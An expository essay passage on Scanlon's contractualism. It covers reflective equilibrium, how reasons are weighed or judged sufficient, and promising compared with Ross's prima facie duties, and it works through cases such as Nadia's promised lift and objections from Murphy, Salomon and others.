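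A transcendental argument would be a counterexample to Scanlon's claim if it worked, because its conclusion would bind people whether or not it fitted the rest of their beliefs. They would still have to assess it as they assess everything else, by checking its steps and becoming suspicious if it ended in a duty to kill at random. But Scanlon cannot dismiss transcendental arguments just by pointing out that people have to reflect on them. He needs to show that they fail, and he says little about this in the 2025 draft. He finds Kant's attempt to ground morality in the conditions of rational agency unconvincing. He suspects that its appeal comes from Kant's substantive ideas about treating people as ends in themselves, which are attractive as ways of living with others. Many readers of Korsgaard have a similar difficulty with the step from valuing one's own humanity to valuing everyone's. This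 part of Scanlon's case rests more on the poor record of such arguments than on proof that they must fail.

### The charge of conservatism

Brandt and R. M. Hare both worried that considered judgments may be little more than prejudices, and that putting prejudices in good order does not improve them. A slave-owner in 1790 could have been calm, educated and quite certain of his property rights. He might also have felt a vague unease at seeing a family separated at an auction. If he had followed Rawls's advice to discard judgments in which he had little confidence, he would have discarded that unease, even though it was the judgment worth keeping.

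Defenders of the method answer that it permits far more change than its critics assume. DePaul distinguishes a conservative version from a radical one. On the conservative version, people revise their judgments only to remove inconsistencies, and the strength of their initial commitments determines which judgments they revise. DePaul remarks that a machine could perhaps do most of this work. On the radical version, people may revise a judgment whenever reflection suggests it, even if they end up with an outlook quite unlike their earlier one, as someone might after reading Marx or Nietzsche. Knight prefers the radical version because the conservative one assumes that people already have as much moral truth as they ever will. Rawls probably favors the radical version too, since he wrote that a person's sense of justice may or may not undergo a radical shift, and he treated even his firmest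 convictions as provisional.

Knight goes further and requires people to seek out experiences that could correct for their upbringing. A white middle-class man might watch a film about the daily lives of black working-class women, even if there is no philosophy in it. Knight also wants inquirers to take other people's moral judgments seriously, while keeping the final decision for themselves. Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit did something similar in their research on social disadvantage. They interviewed disadvantaged people and those who provide services to them, and revised their theory in response.

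In the 2025 draft, Scanlon discusses a related complaint, prompted by the philosopher Tyler Burge. Starting with common-sense morality and then looking for reasons to accept it may seem too respectful of it, when one could ask directly which standards people have most reason to accept. Scanlon answers that he has been asking this all along. People start with their considered judgments about right and wrong because those judgments seem to reflect standards they have reason to accept, and the inquiry is meant to find out whether they do.

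The slave-owner might still not have changed his mind, because under the radical version he could revise his convictions but would not have to. The contractualist test may help him more than the general method, because he could not apply it without counting the reasons of the people he owns. If he did this honestly, he would find it hard to think that his own convenience was a sufficient answer. But he would have to accept the test first, and he could find grounds for doing so only among the things that already seemed true to him.

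### An intuitionist's use of the method

Most philosophers regard reflective equilibrium as a *coherentist* method, in which beliefs are justified by fitting together. Others regard it as *foundationalist*, meaning that some beliefs have a justification that they do not get from other beliefs. Knight argues that the method combines the two. Two sets of judgments and principles might be equally coherent but contradict each other. A person who seeks reflective equilibrium will accept the set that contains the judgments she actually makes, and coherence cannot explain why she is right to prefer it. Her judgments must therefore have some justification of their own, even if she may later give them up.

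An intuitionist like Audi can accept all of this, holding that intuitions give people some initial justification and that people should then test them against principles, arguments and each other. Scanlon's argument excludes an older and more rigid intuitionism, whose supporters treat a class of truths as settled before inquiry starts and beyond revision afterwards. Ross is harder to place, because he treated the moral convictions of thoughtful and well-educated people as the data of ethics and was willing to discard those that did not survive reflection, but also claimed to be certain of his prima facie duties.

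Reflective equilibrium does not settle whether contractualism or intuitionism is correct. After long reflection, an intuitionist may be surer that Anna acted wrongly than of any account of why. Maya may instead find that the contractualist explanation makes sense of too much to dismiss. Both will have reached equilibrium. Maya's position is better only if her judgments about which reasons are sufficient to reject a principle are credible enough to support the verdicts she bases on them.

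## How reasons for and against are weighed

Scanlon believes that there are facts, and truths about which choices those facts are sufficient reasons for, but he denies that people also compare a separate quantity called weight. When Maya judges that a diary-keeper's reasons are good enough to rule out Anna's principle, she seems to be weighing privacy against curiosity on a pair of scales, but Scanlon thinks this picture is misleading. He set out this view in the fifth lecture of *Being Realistic about Reasons* and returned to it in the 2025 draft.

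### Sufficiency before strength

According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Scanlon treats being a reason as a relation with four terms, which he writes R(p, x, c, a), meaning that a fact p is a reason for a person x in circumstances c to do a. The heat of a stove is a reason for a cook to keep her hand away, but it might not be a reason for a cook in thick oven gloves.

Being a sufficient reason is a relation between the same four terms. As Sampson (2015), in *Against Scanlon's Theory of the Strength of Practical Reasons*, explains it, nobody can criticise a person as irrational for treating such a reason as good enough to act on. Scanlon then uses sufficiency to define outweighing. Suppose someone can do a or b but not both, and that p is a reason to do a while q is a reason to do b. Then q outweighs p if:

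1. q is a sufficient reason to do b;
2. p is not a sufficient reason to do a;
3. p would have been a sufficient reason to do a if q had been absent and everything else that bears on the choice had stayed as similar as possible.

Fogal and Risberg (2023), in *The weight of reasons*, illustrate the definition with a man who likes soda. The taste is a reason to drink it, and the harm to his health is a sufficient reason not to. If soda were harmless, the taste would be a sufficient reason to drink it. So the harm outweighs the taste. The third condition matters because some reasons are too weak to justify an act even when little opposes them, and it would be odd to call those outweighed.

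The definition covers only reasons for incompatible acts, but Scanlon extends it to reasons for the same act by comparing each with a reason for doing something else. A sore throat and a suspected appendicitis are both reasons to see a doctor today. A friend's wedding might outweigh the sore throat but not the suspected appendicitis, which is what makes the appendicitis the stronger reason. Scanlon calls the strength of a reason "an essentially comparative notion".

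One of his arguments against weights is that no single property, such as the amount of pleasure or value an act would produce, could determine the strength of every reason. This is not very convincing because, as Fogal and Risberg reply, weight might depend on different things in different cases. The weight of a reason to act might depend on the good the act would do, and the weight of a reason to believe something might depend on the evidence.

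Scanlon has a better argument in the draft, based on two ways people talk about reasons. They say that the heat of the stove *is* a reason, and also that it *provides* one. The second phrasing suggests that the reason is separate from the heat and has its own weight. Scanlon thinks there is only the heat, which is or isn't a sufficient reason for a certain choice. When people "balance" reasons, they are deciding whether some facts are sufficient reasons in view of others.

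### What a scale would add

Suppose Lena could spend Saturday helping her brother move house, or stay in town, where she would have time both to rest and to see a film with a friend. Her reason to help has a weight of 8, her reason to rest 5 and her reason to see the film 4, and weights add up. Her reason to help outweighs each of the other two, but together they outweigh it by 9 to 8. If her brother offers a good lunch, with a weight of 2, the reasons to help are stronger by 10 to 9. She can get all these results by adding and comparing weights, without thinking any further about her brother.

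On Scanlon's account, Lena might judge that her brother's move is a sufficient reason to give up resting, and also a sufficient reason to give up the film. These judgments don't settle whether it is a sufficient reason to give up both. She has to consider that separately, and even then she can't say how much stronger the reasons on one side are.

To apply the contractualist test, a person takes one individual's reason R for rejecting a principle and asks whether it is sufficient given all the reasons, O1 to On, that count against rejecting it. If it is, the principle fails, whether R is barely or overwhelmingly sufficient. A utilitarian who adds up happiness needs a common unit for everyone's happiness, but Scanlon needs only a partial ordering of reasons and sets of reasons, which may leave some unranked.

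This simplicity requires Scanlon to make more separate judgments. Ten opposing reasons can combine in 1,023 ways. Someone using additive weights could answer the question for every combination from eleven numbers, while Scanlon would need a new judgment for each combination that came up.

But weights save this labour only if reasons combine in a regular way, and often they don't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons* describes someone deciding whether to go for a run. Heat and rain are each a reason not to go, but together they are a weaker reason than either alone, because the rain cools the runner. So the pleasure of running might be sufficient reason to run when it is both hot and rainy, but not when it is only one of the two. Adding fixed positive weights for heat and rain could not produce those results, but a list of yes-or-no verdicts can record them.

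Defenders of weights reply that heat and rain are not fundamental reasons. They matter only because they make running miserable, so one should weigh the misery. Fundamental reasons can still overlap. If a shot would cause someone pain and would cause him severe pain, nobody should count these as two complaints. Chris Tucker's *The Weight of Reasons* (2025), the fullest recent defence of weighing, therefore restricts addition to fundamental reasons that don't overlap, for fully specified options, with the rest of the context held fixed. This position is reasonable, though it requires a good deal of judgment before one can start adding.

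### The father who is still at work

Scanlon also believes that reasons can add up. His example is a father deciding whether to stay late to revise a paper. At home, his wife hopes he will help with a project, and his daughter wants him to hear her practise her music. Each request is a reason to leave, and Scanlon thinks the two together may determine whether revising the paper is still a sufficient reason to stay.

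If only his wife wants help, the paper may be a sufficient reason to stay, provided the journal is waiting. It might also be sufficient if only his daughter wants him to listen. If both want him, it may not be. Neither request has become more urgent, and he hasn't measured an hour of violin scales against an hour of putting up shelves. He has only recognised that he would be turning down two people for the sake of one paper.

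His wife and his daughter each have their own wish, but both wishes are reasons *for him*. He adds them together within his own decision, and hardly anyone would object to that. Scanlon later relies on this point to explain how many people's reasons bear on one person's objection.

Someone who assigns weights to reasons could get the same pattern by giving the paper a weight of 6 and each request a weight of 4. If the daughter hardly cared, and her request had a weight of only 1, he could stay. Scanlon would have to judge that case afresh, and he admits that he has no general explanation of how several opposing reasons together make another one insufficient. He can at least say when opposing reasons don't add up. If the wife's project is to find the daughter an audience, for example, both requests give the father the same reason.

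### Five hours of pain and five minutes

Some reasons concern things that people can measure, such as time. A person has stronger reason to avoid five hours of pain than five minutes of the same pain, and stronger reason to want five extra years of life than five extra days. But even in these cases, measuring the time may not be enough to determine how strong each reason is.

Scanlon denies that the strength of a reason must be proportional to a natural quantity, such as how long a pain lasts. The pain's duration is a natural fact, while the strength of the reason it gives someone to act is a normative one. Five hours of pain last sixty times as long as five minutes, but it doesn't follow that the reason to avoid them is sixty times as strong, or even that "sixty times as strong" means anything. Two sisters could disagree about whether a five-hour headache is a sufficient reason to miss their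 cousin's wedding without either being wrong about how long it will last.

Equal amounts of pain relief can also provide reasons of unequal strength. Scanlon is inclined to agree with Derek Parfit that the reason to relieve someone's pain may vary in strength with how badly off the person would otherwise be. An hour's relief may matter more to someone who has been in pain for a month than to someone with a first headache. Many reasons that bear on moral principles, such as the diary-keeper's reason to want to go to work without worrying, have no natural unit.

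Scanlon concedes that this makes his theory less clear and perhaps less explanatory. Contractualism looks most impressive when it answers a disputed question about right and wrong by making an obvious comparison, such as between losing a leg and getting a bruise. When the comparison itself requires careful judgment, an intuitionist may wonder whether it is any easier than the moral question it was meant to answer.

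### Questions that may have no answer

Scanlon says that, as far as anyone can tell, facts about reasons are not fully determinate, and that if contractualism is correct, the same may be true of facts about right and wrong. Thomas Nagel, reviewing Scanlon's 2014 book in The New York Review of Books, contrasts this with arithmetic, where mathematicians are confident that every question has a correct answer, even if nobody will ever find it. Scanlon sees no ground for similar confidence about reasons. For example, there may be no fact about exactly how much boredom is a sufficient reason to leave a friend's recital early.

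This is different from a case in which both options are reasonable. Someone choosing between a career in philosophy and one in law may have sufficient reason for either, and that can be a definite fact. Ruth Chang points out that a small improvement to one option, such as an extra 100 dollars a year for the philosopher, would not normally settle the choice. It would if the two careers had been exactly equal, because the smallest addition breaks a tie. Chang concludes that two options can be "on a par", a relation distinct from being better, worse or equal. Scanlon has less trouble with the example, because both careers are reasonable before and after the raise.

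Other defenders of weights, following Joshua Gert, give each reason two weights. The *justifying* weight is how strongly the reason counts toward making an act permissible, and the *requiring* weight is how strongly it counts toward making the alternatives impermissible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a bystander who could save a child from a fire but would be severely burned. Avoiding the burns might have a justifying weight of 500 and a requiring weight of 5, while saving the child has 100 of each. Staying out is permissible because 500 is more than 100, and going in is permissible because 100 is more than 5. Scanlon could say that the burns are a sufficient reason to stay out but not a conclusive one. The numbers are more precise, but they were chosen to fit the verdicts, so it is hard to see what more they explain about this case.

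Scanlon's method runs into difficulty when people on both sides have sufficient reason to reject the principles that go against them. Suppose a diary-keeper had sufficient reason to reject every principle that lets people read diaries, and a reader had sufficient reason to reject every principle that stops them. On Scanlon's formula, it would then be wrong to read the diary and also wrong to leave it alone. His partial answer is that someone who rejects a principle is deciding for everybody, and so has to take account of other people's reasons for wanting to choose for themselves. That makes it harder to have sufficient reason for rejecting a principle than for making a private choice, which should make such deadlocks rarer but doesn't rule them out.

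### Whether verdicts need weights to explain them

Fogal and Risberg think Scanlon has the explanation backwards. They hold that a reason is a source of support for an act, and that its weight is how much support it provides. They don't insist that exact numbers can express these amounts. Their main objection is that the truths Scanlon uses to define weight seem to be results of weight. For example, if soda were harmless, its taste would be reason enough to drink it. The natural explanation is that the harm is a weightier reason than the taste, but Scanlon can't use this explanation because he defines weight in terms of such truths.

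Scanlon can answer that the facts explain the verdict. The harm is a sufficient reason for the man not to drink soda because the soda will rot his teeth and shorten his life, and all he gets in return is a pleasant taste. Saying that the harm also has more weight adds little. Fogal and Risberg leave it to moral theory to decide how much support any given fact provides, so on their account too people have to consider the damage and the taste. The reply is fair for single verdicts, but it is weaker as an account of why verdicts across many cases form a pattern. A person who judges thousands of cases would expect some order among them, and amounts of support would explain that order.

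They also complain that the definition deals with only one person's reasons, although people readily say that one woman's reason to rescue a drowning child is stronger than another man's reason to comfort a frightened one. The contractualist test never requires a comparison of that form, even though it sets Ben's objection against Anna's curiosity. It concerns one person who wants to reject a principle, and everyone else's reasons count as reasons for that person not to reject it.

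In a stranger counterexample from Sampson, a man with a broken leg has reason to go to hospital, and a man whose legs have just been blown off by a land mine has much stronger reason. Nobody could be in both conditions at once, so the two reasons never compete. Scanlon suggested to Sampson that they could be compared by imagining two situations, as similar as possible apart from the injury, in which the man's mother urgently needs his help. If the lost legs are a sufficient reason to leave her and the broken leg is not, then the lost legs are the stronger reason. Sampson replaces the mother with a mob that patrols every road to every hospital and kills anyone without two legs. The broken leg is then a sufficient reason to set out and the lost legs are not, so Scanlon's method reverses the ranking.

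Scanlon could say that the comparison is unfair because the mob gives one man a reason to stay at home that the other lacks. A fair comparison would keep the opposing reasons the same. If that means equally strong, his definition of strength is circular. If it means only that the same facts oppose going, those facts can still differ in strength. For example, a man who has just lost his legs can't do much for his mother, so her need is a weaker reason for him to stay. Scanlon requires the situations to be as normatively similar as possible but, as Fogal and Risberg note, doesn't explain what that similarity is. His definition probably works well enough for choices people actually face, but less well as a complete theory of strength.

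### The lack of a procedure

Scanlon gives no formula for deciding when reasons are sufficient, so a reader who can't decide a hard case may feel that he has only told her to decide it. He does tell her which question to ask and whose reasons to include. If the balance of those reasons is less clear than she would like, he thinks contractualism may not be at fault.

A set of scales would not help someone weighing reasons unless she already had the weights, and she would have to get those from the same sort of judgment. But it could make her consistent. With fixed weights, if she ranks one reason above a second and the second above a third, she must also rank the first above the third.

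Even this discipline can mislead, as an example from Frances Kamm shows. A woman has promised to meet a friend at a café, and on the way she passes the burning house with the child inside. If she could save the child safely, she would have to break her promise and do so. Because she would be severely burned, she may stay out. But if she stays out, she must keep her promise rather than stand and watch. Avoiding the burns seems at least as strong a reason as saving the child, and saving the child is a much stronger reason than keeping the promise, yet avoiding the burns does not excuse missing the friend.

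The solution is that she avoids the burns just as well by walking to the café. Some defenders of weights say that the reason for standing by weighs heavily against going into the fire but not at all against keeping the promise. They can say this and still assign weights to reasons, but then the weight of a reason depends on the alternative it is compared with. This brings them closer to Scanlon's claim that strength is comparative.

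### Reasons that change with the circumstances

Jonathan Dancy has drawn a more radical conclusion from the way reasons depend on context. A promise is normally a reason to do what one promised, but perhaps not if somebody extracted it by threats. Someone's enjoyment of an activity is normally a reason to help her do it, but if the activity is humiliating people, her enjoyment is a reason not to help. Someone's need for help is a stronger reason for a passer-by to act when nobody else is around, and a weaker one when the trouble is the person's own fault. *Holism* is the view that a consideration can change its force in this way, and *atomism* is the view that it always counts in the same direction and to the same degree.

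Particularists, as *Particular Reasons* (Berker 2007) describes them, treat reasons as the basis of everything else in ethics but think nobody can say in finite terms when a feature gives rise to a reason. On this view, the search for true moral principles without exceptions is hopeless. That would be a serious problem for Scanlon, because his test applies to principles.

Scanlon can easily accept holism. His relation R(p, x, c, a) has a separate place for the circumstances, and in the draft he rejects the idea that one reason contributes to a decision independently of the others. But he also thinks that if a fact is a reason for one person in certain circumstances, it is a reason for anyone in those circumstances, which is already a general claim. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he regards much of our thinking about reasons as a search for exceptions and thinks that finding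 one clarifies what we believed all along.

Holism does not lead to particularism by itself. The rule "Promises are reasons unless somebody extracted them by threats" makes the force of a promise depend on context, but people can still state and teach it. Particularists also need to claim that the list of conditions never ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Tucker and Richard Holton doubt that the case for holism supports this claim. Berker and Gert have argued that particularism also conflicts with common-sense features of reasons, though Andrea Lechler has defended it against Berker. The difficulty is that calling something a reason for an act means that it helps to justify the act. If there is no pattern in when it does so or in how it combines with other reasons, it becomes unclear what someone learns from being told that it is a reason.

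Scanlon could also answer Dancy from within contractualism. People want principles partly so that they can rely on each other, and they can't rely on a standard whose exceptions nobody can foresee. So everyone has some reason to reject principles that are endlessly sensitive to detail, however well these would fit each case. Dancy might reply that people can rely on a friend's good judgment without any principle, but this is less true of strangers and flatmates. Scanlon can allow some open-ended exceptions, as his treatment of promises shows, as long as people can roughly predict how others will apply them.

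Dancy's example of humiliation also bears on Anna's diary-reading. If the pleasure of humiliating people is no reason to do it, perhaps the pleasure of reading Ben's secrets is no reason to read them, and Maya should not have counted it. But if Scanlon excludes the pleasure because snooping is wrong, he assumes the verdict he wanted to explain. He does better to count it, as Maya did, and judge it insufficient. This approach is less comfortable when someone enjoys humiliating others, because it treats her enjoyment as a reason that the victim's distress has to outweigh. Scanlon may prefer to say that such enjoyment is no reason, and that this is a judgment about reasons rather than about right and wrong. An intuitionist will doubt that anyone could reach that judgment without already seeing that cruelty is wrong.

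## Breaking a promise to help someone: Scanlon and Ross

Nadia has promised to drive her friend Paul to the station at seven, in time for the only train that will get him to a job interview. On the way to his house she finds a cyclist lying beside an empty road with a badly broken leg. Her phone has no signal, so she cannot call an ambulance or ask Paul to release her from the promise. If she takes the cyclist to hospital, Paul will miss his interview.

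Almost everyone, including Ross and Scanlon, would say that she should help the cyclist. Now suppose that the cyclist isn't hurt but has a puncture, and is on his way to an interview for a slightly better job than the one Paul wants. A lift would do him slightly more good than it would do Paul, but most people would still expect Nadia to keep her promise, and Ross and Scanlon would agree. They disagree about why she should break her promise to help the cyclist with a broken leg but not the one with a puncture.

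### Fidelity against beneficence

In *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, a chapter of *The Right and the Good*, Ross (1930) discusses a man who has promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose but could help accident victims by breaking the appointment. Utilitarians say he should break it because he will do more good that way. Ross thinks this misdescribes the man's reasoning. In his view, the man has a prima facie duty to keep his word and another to relieve distress, and he helps the victims because he judges that relieving distress is "more of a duty" in these circumstances.

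Fidelity and beneficence are on Ross's list of duties, which he does not claim is complete. The others are to make amends for past wrongs, repay kindness, see that people get what they deserve, improve oneself and avoid injuring others. Each rests on a different fact. Nadia's duty to Paul rests on her having made him a promise, while her duty to the cyclist rests only on her ability to improve his condition. Ross complains that utilitarians treat other people only as possible beneficiaries, which in Paul's case leaves out the fact that Nadia has given him her word.

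Ross thinks that people know these duties as they know simple arithmetic. A child finds that two matches and two matches make four, finds the same with balls on a wire, and eventually sees that it must be so. In the same way, people notice that it is right, as far as that goes, to keep this promise and that one, and come to see that this duty belongs to the nature of a promise. Ross admits that he can't prove this to a doubter and can only ask the doubter to think again.

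Nadia can't be equally certain of what she ought to do on the road. Ross says she can study the situation and form a "considered opinion", but never more than that. Any act will affect many people in ways she can't foresee. Even if she could foresee them, she would have no principle for getting from the various prima facie duties to a verdict. Ross compares this to judging a poem, which may be beautiful in some respects and not in others. Nobody deduces how beautiful the whole poem is from its parts. As a rough guide, he says promises normally come before beneficence unless the good at stake is very great and the promise comparatively trivial. Paul's interview isn't trivial, so Nadia has to take what Ross calls a moral risk.

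Ross uses numbers to explain why the cyclist with the puncture has to wait. In his example, keeping a promise would produce 1,000 units of good for the person it was made to, and breaking it would produce 1,001 for somebody else. Ross doesn't think the one extra unit justifies breaking the promise. A utilitarian may reply that these figures leave out the effects on trust. If keeping the promise strengthens trust by x and breaking it weakens trust by y, the totals are 1,000 + x for keeping it and 1,001 − y for breaking it, so keeping it probably produces more good. Ross therefore raises the other person's benefit to 1,000 + x + y + z, where z can be as small as we like. After subtracting y, breaking the promise produces 1,000 + x + z, which is better by z. The utilitarian now has to recommend breaking it, and Ross doubts that anyone who reflects on promises will agree.

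### Scanlon's principle of fidelity

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts theories of promising by what they take to create the obligation, such as a special power to bind oneself, a social convention or the expectations of the person who receives the promise. Scanlon's theory is of the last kind. Salomon (2024), in *Maxim and Principle Contractualism*, quotes the version in the 1998 book, which Scanlon called Principle F. Applied to Nadia, it requires her to give Paul the lift, unless he agrees to do without it or she has some special justification, if:

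1. she voluntarily and intentionally leads him to expect it;
2. she knows that he wants to be sure of it;
3. she means to make him sure, and has good reason to think that she has;
4. he knows that she has these beliefs and intentions;
5. she wants him to know this, and knows that he does;
6. he knows that she has this knowledge and this intention.

Scanlon states the principle of fidelity more simply in the 2025 draft. Someone who has given an assurance, and has good reason to believe that the other person wants it and may rely on it, normally has a conclusive reason to do as she said, provided the act is permissible as far as she can tell. People have strong reason to want to be able to give and receive such assurances, and so to reject a principle that lets others go back on them. Nadia might object that the principle of fidelity burdens her, but she could have avoided this by not offering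 the lift.

The word "normally" leaves room for exceptions, which Scanlon tests in the same way. If the principle allowed no exceptions, the injured cyclist could reasonably reject it, because it would leave him beside the road for the sake of somebody's interview. But suppose an assurance stopped binding whenever breaking it would help a third party more than keeping it would help the recipient. Nadia would then have told Paul only that she would drive him unless she found a better use for her car. Scanlon thinks this would make assurances meaningless, so anyone who wants to give or rely on them could reasonably reject a principle with this exception.

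Between these extremes, Scanlon arrives at a schema that lets Nadia break her word when she has no other way to help someone in serious need, but doesn't specify how serious the need must be. Everson (2007) points out in *A Unified Moral Terrain?* that Scanlon already held in the 1998 book that applying even so simple a principle as "keep your promises" requires judgment.

To reach this judgment, Nadia has to compare the cyclist's leg with Paul's interview and also consider how much an exception for such cases would weaken people's ability to give and rely on assurances. An exception for serious injuries would weaken it very little, since such emergencies are rare and easy to recognise. Paul would hardly have turned down the lift if she had mentioned the exception beforehand. An exception for slightly better job prospects would weaken it much more, because someone nearby could nearly always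 make better use of a lift.

Ross's view also lies between the same two extremes. Kant thought the duty to keep promises had no exceptions to relieve distress, while Moore and Hastings Rashdall thought the only duty was to produce the most good. Ross rejects both views because neither fits what people really think, which matters more to him than simplicity. Scanlon rejects the corresponding principles because somebody would have good enough reason to object to living under them.

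### Assurance and Mill's idea of security

Most of Scanlon's argument depends on the wish for assurance. John Stuart Mill called this assurance "security" in *Utilitarianism* and considered it an especially important form of utility. Scanlon describes it instead as something that everyone has particularly strong reason to want. With luck, Paul might get lifts all his life from people who don't care about promises, but he could never plan on one. To be secure, he needs to know that the people around him won't treat a slightly better use of the car as enough reason to leave him waiting.

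Security includes more than protection from wasted preparations. Course notes for Pomona College's *Hume, Kant, & Nietzsche Spring 2023* (2023) describe Scanlon's example of the guilty secret, in which a man asks someone to promise not to tell an embarrassing story about him. He would have done nothing differently without the promise, but it still gives him assurance. The notes' writer is unsure how this differs from merely expecting the other person to keep quiet. According to *Generic Moral Grounding*, the difference is that the man gains some control over what will happen.

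Another of Scanlon's examples is harder for him. A mother promises her daughter a sewing machine that the daughter doesn't want, and the daughter keeps quiet to spare her mother's feelings. Scanlon holds that if the mother found out, the daughter could not insist on having the machine. *Generic Moral Grounding* objects that this depends on how the mother finds out. If the daughter tells her, the daughter thereby releases her from the promise. If an aunt tells her, the aunt may be mistaken or the daughter may have changed her mind, so the mother still needs the daughter's consent. The promise seems to bind the mother even though her daughter doesn't want the assurance.

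Niko Kolodny and R. Jay Wallace object that Scanlon's account is circular. Paul feels sure of his lift because he thinks the promise binds Nadia, but on Scanlon's principle it binds her only because she has made him sure. Encarnacion (2024), in *Reviving the Assurance Conception of Promising*, defends Scanlon against this objection but thinks his theory wrongly implies that some people can't make binding promises. A notorious liar might be an example. If nobody believes him, he can't give anyone assurance, but it would be strange if his bad record freed him from his promises. Encarnacion modifies the theory to avoid this result. Ross doesn't face this problem, because he thinks a promise creates a claim whether or not anyone feels assured by it.

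### A promise to a dying friend

Suppose Paul is dying, and Nadia promises to spend the money he leaves her on publishing his poems. After his death she learns that the same money would pay for treatment that a neighbour's child badly needs. Nobody else knows about the promise, and Paul can no longer be disappointed.

Scanlon thinks she should consider a principle that lets survivors break such promises. She should ask whether people's reason for wanting to be able to make binding promises in these cases is enough to reject that principle, given the burden that rejecting it would place on others. People have strong reason to want some say over what happens after they die, when they can no longer check on anyone. But the child has a strong reason to want the exception. Scanlon admits that the answer may be unclear, and thinks this is why the question seems difficult.

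Ross used a similar case to criticise utilitarians. Two men are dying together, alone, and one of them could still keep a promise to the other. Keeping or breaking it will have no effect on general confidence in promises. Ross suspects that anyone who thinks this cancels the duty hasn't reflected on what a promise is. He also suspects that utilitarians greatly exaggerate how much a single breach weakens trust.

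Scanlon can accept both points. He asks how secure people could be under a principle that permitted breaches of this kind, so his argument doesn't depend on the damage done by this one. A dying man has as much reason as anyone to object to a principle that lets others break their promises when nobody will know. So Scanlon can explain why secrecy doesn't release Nadia from her promise, but he still leaves her to judge whether the child's illness does.

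### Explanation or redescription

Scanlon expects critics to say that he has only restated what people normally think about promises. He answers that he has explained, in terms of reasons, why they should think it. He also acknowledges that his view is close to Ross's. His schematic principle states what Ross called a prima facie duty, and it may be true that the cyclist's need could excuse Nadia only if leaving him would have been wrong had she made no promise. He disagrees with Ross about how Nadia should then decide. Ross would have her ask which duty is more pressing, while Scanlon would have her ask whether people have sufficient reason to reject a principle that includes or omits a particular exception.

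This difference matters most when little seems to depend on the particular promise. For example, a counsellor who has promised to keep what her clients tell her secret could do one client a good deal of good by passing on a harmless detail about another, who would hardly mind. If she weighs this promise against this benefit, she may well decide to pass it on. But if counsellors were free to pass on whatever they judged to be harmless, clients would tell them less. Ross could also conclude that she should keep quiet, by saying that the promise is weightier than it looks. The obvious way to explain why is to mention what clients need to be able to rely on.

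Ross's best reply is that this doesn't explain why Nadia owes the lift to Paul. Ross says that someone who makes a promise enters into a new relation with one particular person, which creates a duty that doesn't reduce to concern for society at large. If she drives off with the man who has the puncture, Paul will complain that she promised *him*, not that she acted on a principle that people in general have reason to reject. Scanlon does connect the principle to Paul, since Paul is one of those who could object to it, but the connection is less direct than in Ross's account.

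Ross would add that he is surer that promises bind than of any theory about why they do. He claims to know that they bind, and he tests theories against such knowledge. If a careful comparison of reasons implied that promises didn't bind at all, most people would suspect a mistake in the comparison. Scanlon accepts that even his schematic principles may not be self-evident, because they rest on judgments about which reasons are sufficient. He considers them more self-evident than verdicts on particular acts only because they leave the difficult judgments for later.

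Ross points out that people who rightly break a promise still recognise a prima facie duty to keep it. This helps explain why we think Nadia should afterwards phone Paul as soon as she can and help him ask for another interview. If the principle of fidelity contains an exception for injured cyclists, it is less obvious what she has to make up for. Scanlon could say that Paul would have reason to reject an exception that let her break her word without explaining herself or trying to put things right. That seems correct, but the requirement looks as if it was added to fit a verdict already reached.

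Ross's reply is strong on why promises bind at all. It is weaker on exceptions, where Ross can only tell Nadia to study the case until one duty seems more pressing. Scanlon tells her to consider how much people could still rely on each other if they accepted a given exception, which she might otherwise have overlooked. If she should not consider this, Scanlon loses much of his advantage over Ross.

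### Murphy's objection to moral legislation

Murphy thinks Nadia shouldn't consider what would happen if everyone accepted an exception, because, unlike a legislator, she can't count on other people to comply. Similarly, it would be mad to tell neighbours that their legal extension is morally prohibited because the best possible zoning code for New York City, stricter than the present one, would forbid it. Nobody has enacted that code, so its benefits are imaginary.

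The same difficulty arises for promises. Murphy objects to the argument that people have a duty to keep promises because a rule of keeping them would make cooperation easier, which benefits everyone, and would burden nobody very much. He replies that these benefits arise because people generally accept the rule, and that no single broken promise affects them. The benefits don't show that anybody has a duty to keep promises in a world where few people accept the rule. He recognises that Scanlon tries to avoid this objection by starting from the value of assurance to the person who receives a promise, but he doubts that anyone can explain that value without assuming that people generally keep their word.

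Murphy would keep the comparison of reasons but apply it to "cases like this in circumstances like these". If one person invites another to rely on what she says she will do, and he does, Murphy thinks she must do what she can to prevent him from losing by it. His loss would result from what she did, and she didn't have to invite him to rely on her. We can see the force of this argument without imagining a whole society following a rule. But Murphy admits that it doesn't explain promises, which bind even when nobody has relied on them.

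Murphy also reports Clara Lingle's worry that contractualists who ignore the effects of general acceptance will end up just restating their existing moral intuitions. He is less pessimistic but thinks the danger is real, since they will probably have to use reasons with more moral content than benefits and burdens. In the puncture case, if Paul can't mention what would happen to assurances in general, he may have little to say except that Nadia promised, which was Ross's starting point.

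Salomon turns the objection into a counterexample. In an imaginary place he calls Vindictive World, poverty would end if everyone who could afford it gave to charity. Few do, and the people who run the charities are so angry that they do more harm than good with any money they receive. A principle requiring comfortable people to give seems impossible to reject, since its general acceptance would end poverty. But it would be perverse to tell a comfortable person there to give. A contractualist might restrict the principle to places where giving is customary. Salomon replies that the poor could reject this version, because general acceptance of the simpler one would make them far better off.

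### Judging single acts

Sheinman (2011), in *Act and Principle Contractualism*, proposes that contractualists test acts directly instead of principles. On this view, Nadia must do something if nobody could reasonably reject her doing it. Sheinman argues that if contractualists care whether people could reject what somebody does, they should look at the act. Someone who follows a principle nobody could reasonably reject may still do something that an affected person could reasonably reject.

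Scanlon called this challenge "misconceived" in 1998. To justify an act is to give reasons for it, and anyone who does so implies that those reasons would be good enough in similar circumstances, which is already a principle. Bourguignon (2024), in *On the possibility of act contractualism*, accepts that people can't talk about reasons without talking about principles, but denies that this rules out the act-based theory. She argues that the act-based theory gives different verdicts from Scanlon's and fits the motivation for contractualism better. The disagreement is about whether Nadia should consider the effects of everyone's accepting the principle behind her act, and the fact that reasons are general doesn't settle that.

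The act-based theory gets Vindictive World right, because the harm done with the money is an obvious objection to giving it. Salomon thinks it fails elsewhere. He worries that it would require people to give up too much for others, because it ignores how sacrifices add up over a lifetime. He also imagines someone who has arranged to meet a friend for coffee but doesn't turn up because he wants to hear a talk on ethics. The friend had planned to work in the café anyway, so he loses nothing, and he has never been stood up like this before. If we look only at this occasion, the person who goes to the talk has the stronger reason, but he still seems to have treated his friend badly.

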